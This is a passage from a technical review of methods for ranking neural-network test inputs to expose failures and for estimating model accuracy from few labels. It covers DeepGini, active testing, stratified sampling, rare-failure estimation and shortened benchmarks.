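The two rankings above score 0.5 and 0. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues explain why the score divides by the smaller of the labelling budget and the number of failures, using a model with 20 failures and a tester who has 10 labels. Dividing by 20 would cap the score at 0.5 even if every label revealed a failure. With 100 labels, dividing by the budget would cap the score at 0.2, because the model has only 20 failures to find.

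When the budget is smaller than the number of failures, TRC is the share of labelled inputs that are failures, which usually falls as the tester moves down the list. For larger budgets, TRC is the share of all failures found, which cannot fall as the budget grows. Most curves in Li and colleagues' comparison fall and then rise. At a budget of 90% of the inputs, even a random choice scores about 0.9, so scores at large budgets are little help in judging a method. Yang and colleagues average TRC only over budgets up to the number of failures.

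Area ratios can also be calculated over a fixed number of tests. Liu and colleagues' RAUC-500 compares the failure curve with a perfect one over the first 500 tests only. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, DeepGini scored 0.942 over the whole list but 0.541 over the first 500 tests. While labelling those 500 tests, a tester would on average have found little more than half as many failures as with a perfect order. DeepGini still did much better than a random order, which scored 0.063 over the same number of tests.

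### The 2022 replication

Weiss and Tonella compared 39 methods: DeepGini, four other uncertainty scores, ten rankings by surprise and 24 by neuron coverage. They wrote their own code without consulting DeepGini's. Their four case studies were MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and IMDb film reviews. Each had a clean test set and a second set that added corrupted inputs, such as blurred images or reviews with typing errors. They repeated every experiment with 100 separately trained networks because chance in training can change the results. Including those retrained on selected inputs, there were 32,200 models in total.

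The table gives raw APFD in percent, first for the clean set and then for the set with corrupted inputs.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 / 87.8 | 86.4 / 72.4 | 70.9 / 68.9 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Maximum probability | 98.2 / 88.1 | 86.4 / 72.3 | 70.8 / 68.8 | 73.5 / 68.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5 / 69.7 | 76.7 / 71.5 | 61.2 / 57.9 | 66.2 / 65.2 |
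| Boundary coverage | 54.0 / 44.5 | 38.7 / 45.5 | 49.2 / 50.8 | 60.1 / 54.0 |
| Top-1 coverage | 49.8 / 56.0 | 50.5 / 53.7 | 50.1 / 50.6 | 51.4 / 50.0 |

The four softmax scores (DeepGini, maximum probability, margin and entropy) were never more than 1.4 points apart. Most coverage methods stayed near the 50% that a random order scores, although upper-boundary coverage reached 70.4% on the digits with corrupted images. Statistical tests, corrected for 741 pairwise comparisons, confirmed DeepGini's lead over coverage and surprise but not over the other softmax scores.

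Weiss and Tonella used corrupted inputs because they thought the adversarial images in the original experiment had favoured DeepGini. An attack that barely succeeds leaves the right class with almost as high a probability as the wrong one. Adversarial images also depend on the internals of the attacked network, so they are a poor guide to the inputs a deployed model will receive. DeepGini's APFD on digits was above 98% in the original experiment and 87.8% with corrupted digits. Little of this drop comes from a change in the maximum possible APFD, which was about 97% because the networks classified about 94% of the mixed set correctly.

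DeepGini also scored 98.2% on the clean digits in the replication, so the original result may have more to do with MNIST being an easy dataset for DeepGini than with the adversarial images.

### The 2026 comparison

Li and colleagues tested their method DuFP against 23 others, 22 of which can rank a whole test set. They used clean, corrupted and adversarial versions of six datasets, making 18 settings. The table shows each method's average place by APFD and the time it took to rank a clean test set. ATS gives priority to inputs whose softmax outputs differ from those of inputs already chosen, and RTS filters out noisy inputs.

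| Method | Average rank | Settings tested | Ranking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuFP | 1.2 | 18 | 11 seconds to 19 minutes |
| Margin | 5.8 | 18 | under 0.1 seconds |
| Entropy | 5.8 | 18 | under 0.1 seconds |
| PRIMA | 5.8 | 9 | 32 to 71 minutes |
| DeepGini | 6.3 | 18 | under 0.1 seconds |
| NNS | 6.3 | 18 | 1 to 12 seconds |
| Maximum probability | 6.7 | 18 | under 0.1 seconds |
| DATIS, ranking step only | 7.9 | 18 | 15 seconds to 25 minutes |
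| FAST | 8.3 | 18 | 7 seconds to 92 minutes |
| ATS | 9.2 | 18 | 0.2 seconds to 43 minutes |
| CertPri | 10.3 | 9 | 15 to 53 minutes |
| RTS | 10.6 | 9 | 10 to 37 minutes |
| NSS | 10.7 | 12 | 5 seconds to 2 minutes |
| Six surprise methods | 12.6 to 17.4 | 15 or 18 | 14 seconds to over 10 hours |
| Four coverage methods | 13.6 to 18.6 | 9 or 18 | 4 seconds to over 100 hours |

DuFP was the only specialised method with a better average rank than margin or entropy. PRIMA matched them, but it was tested on only three image datasets because its code did not work with the other networks. In the nine settings that used those datasets, PRIMA and entropy both averaged an APFD of about 68.5%, though PRIMA needed at least half an hour per test set.

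DuFP's average rank of 1.2 makes its lead look larger than it usually was. Its APFD exceeded margin's by an average of 2.3 points on clean data, 1.5 on corrupted data and 6.6 on adversarial data. Most of the adversarial gain came from Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, where DuFP led by about 15 points on each. A developer who doesn't expect attacks might gain about two points by using DuFP, but would have to give it access to the training data.

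The surprise methods might have ranked higher without the buckets that Li and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues sorted inputs directly by distance-based surprise, which averaged 0.878 over their 14 clean pairs of network and dataset, close to DeepGini's 0.883.

Small refinements of softmax scores have produced inconsistent results. Li and colleagues found that one such refinement, NNS by Bao and colleagues, mostly worsened results on clean data and improved them on adversarial images. Liu and colleagues found the reverse, with NNS scoring slightly above DeepGini on clean data (0.885 against 0.883) and below it on adversarial images (0.872 against 0.895).

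Weiss and Tonella's times include running the network on every input, unlike the softmax times in the table. Ranking an MNIST test set took them about one second with DeepGini, 11 to 53 seconds with the coverage methods, one minute with the fastest surprise method and nearly 18 minutes with the slowest. One coverage method divides each neuron's range into sections, and they cut the number of sections from 1,000 to 2 to make it feasible.

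### Why softmax scores fail on some attacks

On the adversarial versions of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the four softmax scores had APFDs between 49.6% and 52.1%, about the same as a random order. This seems to contradict both DeepGini's original success and Weiss and Tonella's argument that such images are easy for it.

Differences between the attacks probably explain this, though neither team tested it. DeepFool and CW search for a small change that produces a wrong answer. They might leave a picture of a 7 with a probability of 0.50 for "1" and 0.48 for "7", which would put it near the top of a margin ranking. BIM and PGD alter the image in repeated steps, within a fixed limit on the total change, and can keep going after the answer is wrong. With these attacks, the same picture might end up with 0.99 for "1" and rank below most correctly classified images.

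Li and colleagues attacked each image with a method chosen at random from these four and FGSM, which takes a single step of fixed size. Their test sets were half clean and half attacked. If a ranking puts the barely wrong images first and the confidently wrong ones last, the average can be near 50%.

The mixture of images also matters. Liu and colleagues used sets made up entirely of attacked images, on which DeepGini averaged 0.895 against 0.834 for a random order. The random score implies a failure rate of about 80%. At that rate, DeepGini's result is about 0.68 on the scale from worst to best order, clearly above chance. DeepGini had to rank the failures in these sets only against attacked images that the network still got right, and the network was probably less sure of those than of ordinary images.

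Softmax scores also did well on the adversarial versions of ImageNet-100 and the two text datasets, with APFDs of 76% to 85%. The attacks on ImageNet-100 must often have failed. Half of the images in the mixed set were attacked, but DuFP's APFD of 85.1% on that set is possible only if the network was wrong on at most 30% of its images.

Threshold coverage ranked the adversarial SVHN images best, scoring 69.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because attacks happen to activate rare internal states, but it also scored 67.0% on the clean images, so its success on the adversarial ones probably has little to do with attacks.

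### Many failures with one cause

A ranking can score well by filling its top places with near-copies of one failure. Suppose one set of ten images contains seven failures with the same cause, and another contains four failures with four different causes. TRC favours the first set, though a developer would learn more from the second.

To measure this, *DeepGD* groups failures into estimated causes in four steps.

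1. Run each misclassified image through VGG-16, a widely used image network, and record the features it extracts.
2. Add the image's true class and the class that the model under test predicted.
3. Compress these lists of numbers and group similar ones with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters.
4. Count each cluster as one cause.

The experiments covered six pairs of network and dataset, with accuracies of 83% to 88%, and this procedure found between 85 and 187 causes per pair. A selection's score is the number of distinct causes it reveals, divided by the number of inputs selected or the total number of causes, whichever is smaller. The formula is the same as for TRC, except that it counts causes instead of failures.

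The DeepGD method looks for a set of images that is both uncertain and varied. It measures uncertainty by the average DeepGini score and variety by

$$\mathrm{GD}(S) = \det\left(F_S F_S^{T}\right),$$

where each row of $F_S$ lists the VGG-16 features of one image in the set $S$. For two images whose feature lists have length 1 and form an angle $\theta$, this equals $\sin^2\theta$. It is 0 for identical images, 0.25 at 30° and 1 at 90°. The determinant is also 0 for any set with more images than features, so it can't guide very large selections.

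DeepGD starts with 700 random sets of the required size and improves them over 300 rounds. In each round it combines the most uncertain images from pairs of sets, and swaps some images that add little uncertainty or variety for random ones. Sets with higher uncertainty often have lower variety, so the search ends with several sets, none of which beats another on both. DeepGD picks the set whose scores are closest to the highest uncertainty and highest variety found.

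The table gives the average share of possible causes found over the six pairs.

| Method | 100 images | 300 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGD | 47% | 58% | 72% |
| Maximum probability | 44% | 56% | 70% |
| DeepGini | 42% | 54% | 68% |
| Random choice | 12% | 21% | 31% |

DeepGD beat plain maximum probability by only two to three points, so ranking by uncertainty already reveals many different causes. The largest gap was on digits with the small network LeNet-1, where 100 images chosen by DeepGini revealed 28% of the possible causes and 100 chosen by DeepGD revealed 42%. DeepGD took 200 to 850 seconds per selection, compared with about five for the softmax scores, but that is still a short time if people have to label the images.

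The measure may favour DeepGD, because VGG-16 features define both the variety it selects for and the causes of failure it is scored on finding. To support the measure, *DeepGD* cites earlier checks in which failures in the same cluster had the same cause, and clusters of failures looked very different from clusters of the whole dataset.

An earlier study by the same group, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), checked whether test sets with higher coverage reveal more causes of failure. It tried seven coverage measures in 30 configurations each, and none correlated consistently with the number of causes. Counting duplicate failures therefore does not fully explain the poor results of coverage.

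Liu and colleagues counted failure types more simply, treating each pair of true and predicted classes, such as "cat taken for dog", as one type. When 5% of the CIFAR-100 test images were labelled, their method NCIP found 374 types and DeepGini found 360. This count needs no clustering, but it treats all cats taken for dogs as one problem, whether the cause was fog, an odd pose or a wrong label.

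### Using the chosen tests for retraining

Developers often add the labelled failures to the training data. To test whether a ranking helps with this, Weiss and Tonella compared adding inputs chosen by the ranking with adding the same number of random inputs, and measured accuracy on separate data. On the digits with corrupted images, adding random inputs raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%, and choosing them by DeepGini added another 0.9 points. On clean data, the gain over random choice was at most 0.3 points for any softmax score. Some coverage methods did worse than random choice, in one case by nearly two points.

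*DeepGD* reports larger differences. Retraining with 300 images chosen by DeepGD achieved 38% of the improvement available from retraining on a much larger set of altered images, compared with 30% to 32% for the other methods. But the experiment did not test retraining on randomly chosen images. It also measured accuracy on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the original test images, including copies of the 300 used for retraining.

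Hu and colleagues found that about half of the retraining studies they surveyed measured accuracy on the same data that the new training examples came from. They also cite an experiment in which random selection beat the specialised methods once more than 70% of the candidates came from a shifted distribution. They recommend retraining on the original data together with the new examples, because retraining on shifted examples alone can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

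### Small models and fixed classes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small classifiers, some of them much less accurate than the best available. Weiss and Tonella's CIFAR-10 networks were about 69% accurate, while Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 95.5% on the same dataset. Some networks in *DeepGD* were deliberately undertrained to leave room for improvement. None of these comparisons used a dataset with more than 200 classes. In Hu and colleagues' survey, 69% of the studies of failure-finding used only the original test set, whose inputs resemble the training data.

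There is much less evidence on generated text. Liu and colleagues ran only one test on it, using two small models. One of them, OPT-125m, has 125 million parameters, 560 times fewer than the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example.

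## Estimating a model's overall score from a selected sample

A sample chosen to expose failures gives a misleading score unless the tester weights the results to correct for unequal chances of selection. The weighting makes the score right on average. Selecting inputs this way requires fewer labels than random sampling only if the tester can guess well enough where the model will fail.

### A worked case

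Suppose a test set contains 900 easy inputs and 100 hard ones. The model gets 5% of the easy inputs wrong and 55% of the hard ones, so it fails on 45 + 55 = 100 inputs and its true error rate is 10%. The tester can tell the two kinds apart, for instance by the softmax output, but can label only 100 inputs.

Labelling all the hard inputs would reveal 55 failures and suggest an error rate of 55%. Labelling 50 of each kind would reveal about 30 failures and suggest 30%. Both figures are too high because hard inputs make up a tenth of the test set but far more of the sample. To correct the even split, the tester computes the error rate $\bar e_h$ of each group $h$ separately and weights it by the group's share of the test set:

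$$\hat R = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar e_h$$

This gives an estimate of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples, as long as the tester draws at random within each group, or stratum, and labels at least one input from each. No weighting can correct the sample of 100 hard inputs, because that sample contains no information about the other 900.

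How the tester splits the labels affects the precision. With $n_h$ labels in group $h$ and an error rate of $p_h$ there, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \sum_h \left(\frac{N_h}{N}\right)^2 \frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h}.$$

Jerzy Neyman showed that the variance is lowest when $n_h$ is proportional to $N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, a rule called Neyman allocation. This product is about 196 for the easy group and 50 for the hard one, so the best split is about 80 easy inputs and 20 hard ones.

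| Choice of 100 inputs | Failures found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 3.0 points |
| 90 easy, 10 hard | 10 | 2.6 points |
| 80 easy, 20 hard | 15 | 2.5 points |
| 50 easy, 50 hard | 30 | 2.9 points |
| 20 easy, 80 hard | 45 | 4.4 points |

Random sampling would need about 149 labels to match the precision of the best split, Neyman allocation, which uses about a third fewer. Most of this saving comes from grouping the inputs, since splitting the labels in proportion to group size already lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. The easy group gets most of the labels because a mistake in its estimated error rate affects the overall score nine times as much as the same mistake for the hard group. A tester who uses 80 labels on hard inputs finds three times as many failures as with the best split, but gets a less precise score than with random sampling.

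These figures leave out a small correction for drawing from a limited set without repeats, which would lower the standard errors to about 2.85 points for random sampling and 2.3 points for the best split. More importantly, the calculation treats the error rates as known, but in practice the tester has to guess them in advance. A poor guess reduces the saving but does not bias the estimate.

### A weight for every input

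A tester can also give each input its own probability of selection instead of forming groups. The tester then weights each result by the inverse of that probability, which statisticians call importance weighting. An input with twice the usual chance of selection counts half as much. The result is usually a loss, a penalty for the model's answer. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. Another common loss, called cross-entropy or logarithmic loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so confident mistakes get the largest losses.

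The weights are harder to calculate when the tester never labels the same input twice, because the probabilities change after every draw. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, solved this by splitting the total loss at each step into two parts. The tester knows the loss on the inputs already labelled, and can estimate the rest by dividing the loss on the next input by its probability of selection. Every step therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the total. Averaging the steps equally would give early draws too much influence, so Farquhar and colleagues adjusted the average to remove this effect. For $M$ labels from $N$ inputs, the result is

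$$\hat R_{\mathrm{LURE}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m L_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on the input drawn at step $m$, $q_m$ is that input's probability of selection at that step, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability it would have had in a purely random draw from the remaining inputs. LURE stands for levelled unbiased risk estimator.

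If all the remaining inputs are equally likely to be drawn, every weight is 1 and the formula gives a plain average. In the worked case, a tester could instead draw inputs in proportion to their groups' error rates. Each easy input would have a 0.05% chance of being drawn first, and each hard one a 0.55% chance. A failure on the first draw would count as 1.90 failures if the input was easy and 0.26 if it was hard.

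Drawing inputs in proportion to their true loss would give the exact answer from a single label. In the worked case, the tester would draw only from the 100 failures, each with a probability of 1%, and the first input drawn would have a weight of 0.1, which is the true error rate. This is impossible in practice because the tester would need to know every failure in advance, but the estimate becomes more precise as the predicted losses approach the true ones.

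The formula requires every input that might fail to have some chance of selection. If the tester drew only hard inputs, the formula would give 5.5% on average instead of 10%, because the 45 easy failures would never enter the sample. A fixed ranking such as DeepGini has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues suggest taking the top-ranked input most of the time and a random one otherwise. The estimate is then unbiased but can vary widely between samples. In the worked case, if the tester draws at random a tenth of the time, the formula counts a low-ranked failure drawn early about nine times.

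Testers who only want to retrain the model on the selected inputs may not need the weights. Farquhar and colleagues found that weighting the training examples for small image classifiers made no difference or slightly worsened the results. They argue that networks tend to fit their training data too closely, and that choosing unusually hard examples partly offsets this.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, combined these weights with a surrogate, here a second model that predicts the missing labels.

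1. Run the model under test on every input, and train the surrogate on the same training data.
2. Use the surrogate to predict the loss on each unlabelled input. If the model under test classes an image as a cat and the surrogate gives cat a probability of 0.3, the predicted chance of a mistake is 0.7.
3. Draw one input with probability proportional to its predicted loss, label it, and record its loss and weight.
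4. Retrain the surrogate with the new label, if the computation is affordable.
5. Return to step 2 until the labels run out, then average the weighted losses.

The procedure reduces the number of labels needed, but the model under test must still be run just as many times. A surrogate is most useful if it makes different mistakes from that model. In one experiment, Kossen and colleagues trained an image network on only 250 pictures of clothing and then used the network's own uncertainty to guide which test inputs were drawn. This gave a worse estimate than random sampling. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, gave the best results and took less computation than the other surrogates.

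With normal amounts of training data, Kossen and colleagues used several separately trained networks as the surrogate. Active testing then needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. But these results are based on median errors, which an occasional very bad estimate hardly affects.

When the surrogate is wrong, the main danger is a very bad estimate. If it gives a low probability to an input that the model gets wrong, most samples will miss that input and slightly underestimate the error rate, while the few that include it will greatly overestimate the rate. With 100 labels from 1,000 inputs, a failure drawn first with a hundredth of its chance under uniform sampling gets a weight of about 90 and adds 90 percentage points to the estimate. The underestimates and overestimates cancel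 out on average, but a tester normally has only one sample. Kossen and colleagues limit the overestimates by setting a minimum probability for every input. A minimum of a tenth of the uniform chance would reduce the added error in this example to 9 points.

Even a surrogate that predicts error rates perfectly may not save any labels if the test only counts answers as right or wrong. In the worked case, drawing inputs in proportion to their groups' error rates gives a standard error of 3.0 points, the same as random sampling. The tester finds more failures, but their unequal weights cancel the benefit. Drawing in proportion to the square root of the error rate would lower the standard error to about 2.6 points. Drawing in proportion to the error rate itself does help if the surrogate can practically rule out mistakes on many inputs. This probably explains why Kossen and colleagues also saved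 labels when they estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Evidence from operational testing

Software engineers studied the same problem as part of operational testing. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and Ma, 2019) introduced cross-entropy sampling (CES), which selects inputs that together produce activity in the network's last hidden layer similar to that produced by the full set. In the paper's experiments, CES needed about half as many labels as random sampling. *Practical Accuracy Estimation for Efficient Deep Neural Network Testing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced PACE, which groups the inputs into clusters and picks representative ones from each.

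A representative sample of an accurate model's inputs contains few failures. Guerriero and colleagues designed DeepEST in 2021 to find more failures while still estimating accuracy. It picks the first input at random. Once the sample contains inputs with strong warning signs, such as low confidence or unusual activity, DeepEST makes 80% of its choices by favouring inputs with such signs and the other 20% at random. It then corrects the accuracy estimate for the inputs' unequal chances of selection. With the same number of labels, DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods.

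DeepSample (Guerriero et al., 2024) compared eight sampling methods on nine image classifiers, repeating each test 30 times with 200 labels. The table gives the average number of failures found by five of the methods. The last three used the network's confidence to guide selection.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.6 | 57.3 | 78.0 |
| CES | 15.6 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
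| Neyman allocation over ten groups | 38.4 | 78.7 | 109.2 |
| Draws proportional to lack of confidence | 69.8 | 106.9 | 143.6 |
| DeepEST | 80.5 | 108.7 | 136.4 |

Most of the eight methods estimated accuracy about as precisely as random sampling. CES did no better than random sampling, although it had halved the number of labels needed in its original experiments. DeepEST was less precise, as was a two-stage method whose estimates jumped whenever it drew an input that the network had confidently misclassified. On MNIST, proportional draws found nearly five times as many failures as random sampling with similar precision, which fits the calculation above, but they were less precise on CIFAR-100. For small classifiers, unequal sampling therefore seems more useful for getting both failures and a fair score from the same labels than for reducing the number of labels.

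### Language models with a fixed surrogate

Retraining the surrogate after every label is impractical when it and the model under test are both large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and didn't update the surrogate during the test. The surrogate can be much smaller than the model under test. In their main experiments, they used the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 as surrogates to test both sizes.

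The experiments used four text-classification tasks: judging film reviews, separating opinions from factual sentences, judging financial news and detecting hate speech. Compared with random sampling, active testing reduced the squared error of the estimate by a median of 32%, and typically by 25% to 50%. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction means that active testing needs about a third fewer labels for the same error. The experiments estimated average logarithmic loss, not accuracy, so they do not show that the same saving is possible when estimating accuracy. On MMLU, a harder set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, active testing beat random sampling in most cases but not in the most difficult one.

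Standard active testing runs the model under test on every input to see where it disagrees with the surrogate. Berrada and colleagues found that selecting inputs by the surrogate's uncertainty instead still beat random sampling. This saves runs as well as labels, because the large model under test only has to run on the selected inputs. They also tried a version for benchmarks that already have answers, where the aim is only to reduce runs, by sampling inputs according to the surrogate's loss on the known answer. This beat random sampling on three of the four tasks and roughly matched it on financial news.

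Avoiding these runs matters because a signal from the model under test is useful only if collecting it costs much less than the tests or human reviews it replaces. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on cheaper evaluation.

Wrong labels made active testing do poorly on film reviews when both the surrogate and the model under test were the 70-billion-parameter Llama with examples in its prompt. Both made the same confident predictions on many reviews, so these reviews had little chance of being selected. Some of them had wrong labels, so the model's correct answers counted as errors, with a high loss and a high weight. Of the 45 reviews with the highest losses, 75% had a wrong label. The problem disappeared when the team removed 136 reviews with high losses. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate had worked well without any removals,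 so a stronger surrogate is not always better.

Berrada and colleagues estimate the error from a single test by resampling the weighted losses 1,000 times and measuring how much the averages vary. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true squared error 88% of the time. Resampling can't account for a heavily weighted failure that the original sample missed, so it may give false reassurance when the surrogate is most badly wrong.

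### Longer generated answers

In many evaluations, the answer is a worked solution or a computer program instead of a single word. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) handles such answers by grouping the questions by the tested model's internal activity.

1. Record the activations in a middle layer just before the model begins its answer, compress them, and sort the questions into clusters of equal size.
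2. Label two questions from each cluster.
3. Give each further label to the cluster where it could reduce the uncertainty most. This approximates Neyman allocation, with the variance in each cluster estimated from the labels so far.
4. Within that cluster, pick the question that brings the sample's spread of confidence scores closest to that of the whole cluster.
5. Average the results of the clusters, weighted by their size.

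AcTracer saves labels only, because it needs the activations and usually the confidence of a complete answer for every question.

Huang and colleagues tested AcTracer on five models and eight settings, including trivia, school mathematics and programming. They averaged the relative error over samples of 5% to 50% of each benchmark. AcTracer had the lowest error in 26 of the 32 combinations they tested. On one set of trivia questions, its error with Llama 3 was 37% lower than the best competing method's. The competitors included versions of CES and PACE, but not plain random sampling or the weighted estimator from active testing, so it is unclear how many labels AcTracer saves over random sampling. AcTracer also doesn't choose inputs at random within each cluster, so its estimate is not guaranteed to be right on average.

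The 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, which saved 22.9% of labels on average, keeps that guarantee. They first applied the LURE weights to generated answers, using two measures of a smaller model's uncertainty, but neither version beat random sampling. The smaller model was often confident on questions that were difficult for the larger one, and the weights magnified these mismatches.

Their solution uses the smaller model's ten answers to sort the questions into five groups. One group contains the questions with a semantic entropy of zero, where all ten answers have the same meaning, and the other four divide the rest into equal shares by semantic entropy. The number of labels for each group follows an approximate version of Neyman allocation:

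$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75\right)$$

Here $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is at most 0.5, so the least certain group gets at most about 1.7 times (1.25/0.75) as many labels per question as the most certain group. This limits both the possible gain and the harm from a misleading surrogate. The tester then draws questions at random within each group, runs the large model on them, and combines the groups' scores with the stratified formula from the worked case.

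| Test set | Surrogate and model under test | Labels, random sampling | Labels, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5, 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5, 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL, 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 |

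With 70 labels, the method lowered the squared error by up to 28%. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, its squared error averaged 83.7% of that of random sampling. Dividing the labels by group size alone gave 91.4%, and dividing them using the large model's true results, which no tester would have, gave 82.8%. Dividing the labels among these groups better could therefore add little, and larger reductions in error would need groups that separate right from wrong answers more cleanly. Liu and colleagues tested only answers that could be checked automatically against a key, not essays or other open-ended work, where disagreement between graders adds further error.

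### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Random sampling becomes very expensive when a model almost never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Supporting a claim of 99.999% reliability takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, testing an agent that many times would cost about $552,000. These figures assume that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive in use.

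Wrong labels also limit how low a failure rate a test can measure. If one label in a thousand is wrong, the test can't measure a failure rate of one in 100,000. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) points out that developers tend to retire a benchmark once models score around 95%, because they assume the remaining errors come from faulty or ambiguous questions. Some of those errors can be real model failures.

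*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) avoids bad labels by generating school mathematics problems from templates. Each template has slots for names and numbers, so a program can produce about 100,000 versions and compute the answers. The main cost is then running the model. In the paper's tests, failures often clustered around particular values. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

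Their method learns to draw such values more often:

1. Draw problems with all values equally likely, and run the model on them.
2. Note which values appear in the failures, and raise the probability of those values slightly. Repeat for ten rounds.
3. Mix in some uniform draws, between 10% and 50%, so that no problem becomes too unlikely.
4. Draw the final sample and weight each result by its original probability divided by its new one.

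When 10% of the draws are uniform, no result can have a weight above 10, which prevents the extreme jumps possible in active testing. The learning rounds use the cross-entropy method, which is unrelated to CES.

Kim and colleagues tested three small models on nine templates. Each result was a majority vote over several answers, which filters out random slips and leaves the repeated mistakes. For the same precision, the number of results needed fell by a factor of about 1 to 156, and in most cases by a factor of more than 2. The factor of 156 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template with votes over 16 answers. With votes over 8 answers, the factor on that template was only about 3.

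These factors overstate the practical saving. Kim and colleagues counted a vote over 16 answers as one run, although it takes 16 runs. They also picked the most efficient sample sizes after seeing the results, whereas a tester has to choose a sample size in advance. The method revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would miss. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but their estimated failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%.

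These rates are still more than 20 times as high as the 0.001% that "five nines" allows. At that level, the method may never adjust its probabilities, because they stay fixed until a failure occurs and ten rounds of 1,000 problems would have only about a 10% chance of producing one. For combinations of model and template that produced no failures in a million results, Kim and colleagues could only put an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, at a stricter confidence level of 99%.

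## Building a small test set from earlier models' results

A language model that gets one benchmark question right is likely to get certain other questions right too. A tester who has earlier models' results can find these patterns, run a new model on a few well-chosen questions, and predict its score on the full benchmark. The smaller test set reduces the number of questions the new model must be run on, but it doesn't reduce labelling, because marking the earlier models' answers already required the correct answer to every question.

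### Why a few questions can be enough

In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) ran 87 combinations of language model and prompt on six sets of classification questions. For many pairs of questions, models that were more confident in the right answer to one were also more confident in the right answer to the other. On each set, two to seven underlying patterns were enough to reproduce all the models' probabilities with an average error of about 0.1 or less. Ling and colleagues cite studies of benchmarks including MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) in which fewer than 20% of the questions gave results close to those of the full set.

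Shortening a benchmark starts with a response matrix, a table of which models got which questions right. Each row shows the results of one source model, a model that has already answered the whole benchmark. In this invented example, 1 means a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Source model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 87.5% |
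| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |

Q1, Q2 and Q3 have identical columns, and Q4 differs from them only for model A, so these four form one group. Q5 and Q6 form a second group, and Q7 and Q8 form a third. Three questions, one from each group, therefore contain nearly all the information in the eight.

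Bowyer and colleagues divide the task into two stages, choosing the questions and finding a rule that predicts the full score from the results on them. A simple rule weights each chosen question by the share of the benchmark in its group. Q1 represents four of the eight questions and gets a weight of 0.5, while Q5 and Q7 get 0.25 each. A new model that gets Q1 and Q7 right and Q5 wrong has a predicted score of 75%, compared with 67% for the plain average of its three results.

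Two measures show how well such predictions work. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted score $\hat y_m$ and the true score $y_m$ over $M'$ models:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{M'}\sum_{m=1}^{M'} \lvert \hat y_m - y_m\rvert$$

The weighted rule gives the right score for four of the five source models (B, C, D and E), but gives A 100% instead of 87.5%. The mean absolute error is 12.5/5 = 2.5 percentage points. A fair test would use models whose results were not used to choose the questions.

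Rank correlation measures whether the predictions put models in the right order. A common version, Kendall's $\tau$, compares every pair of models:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

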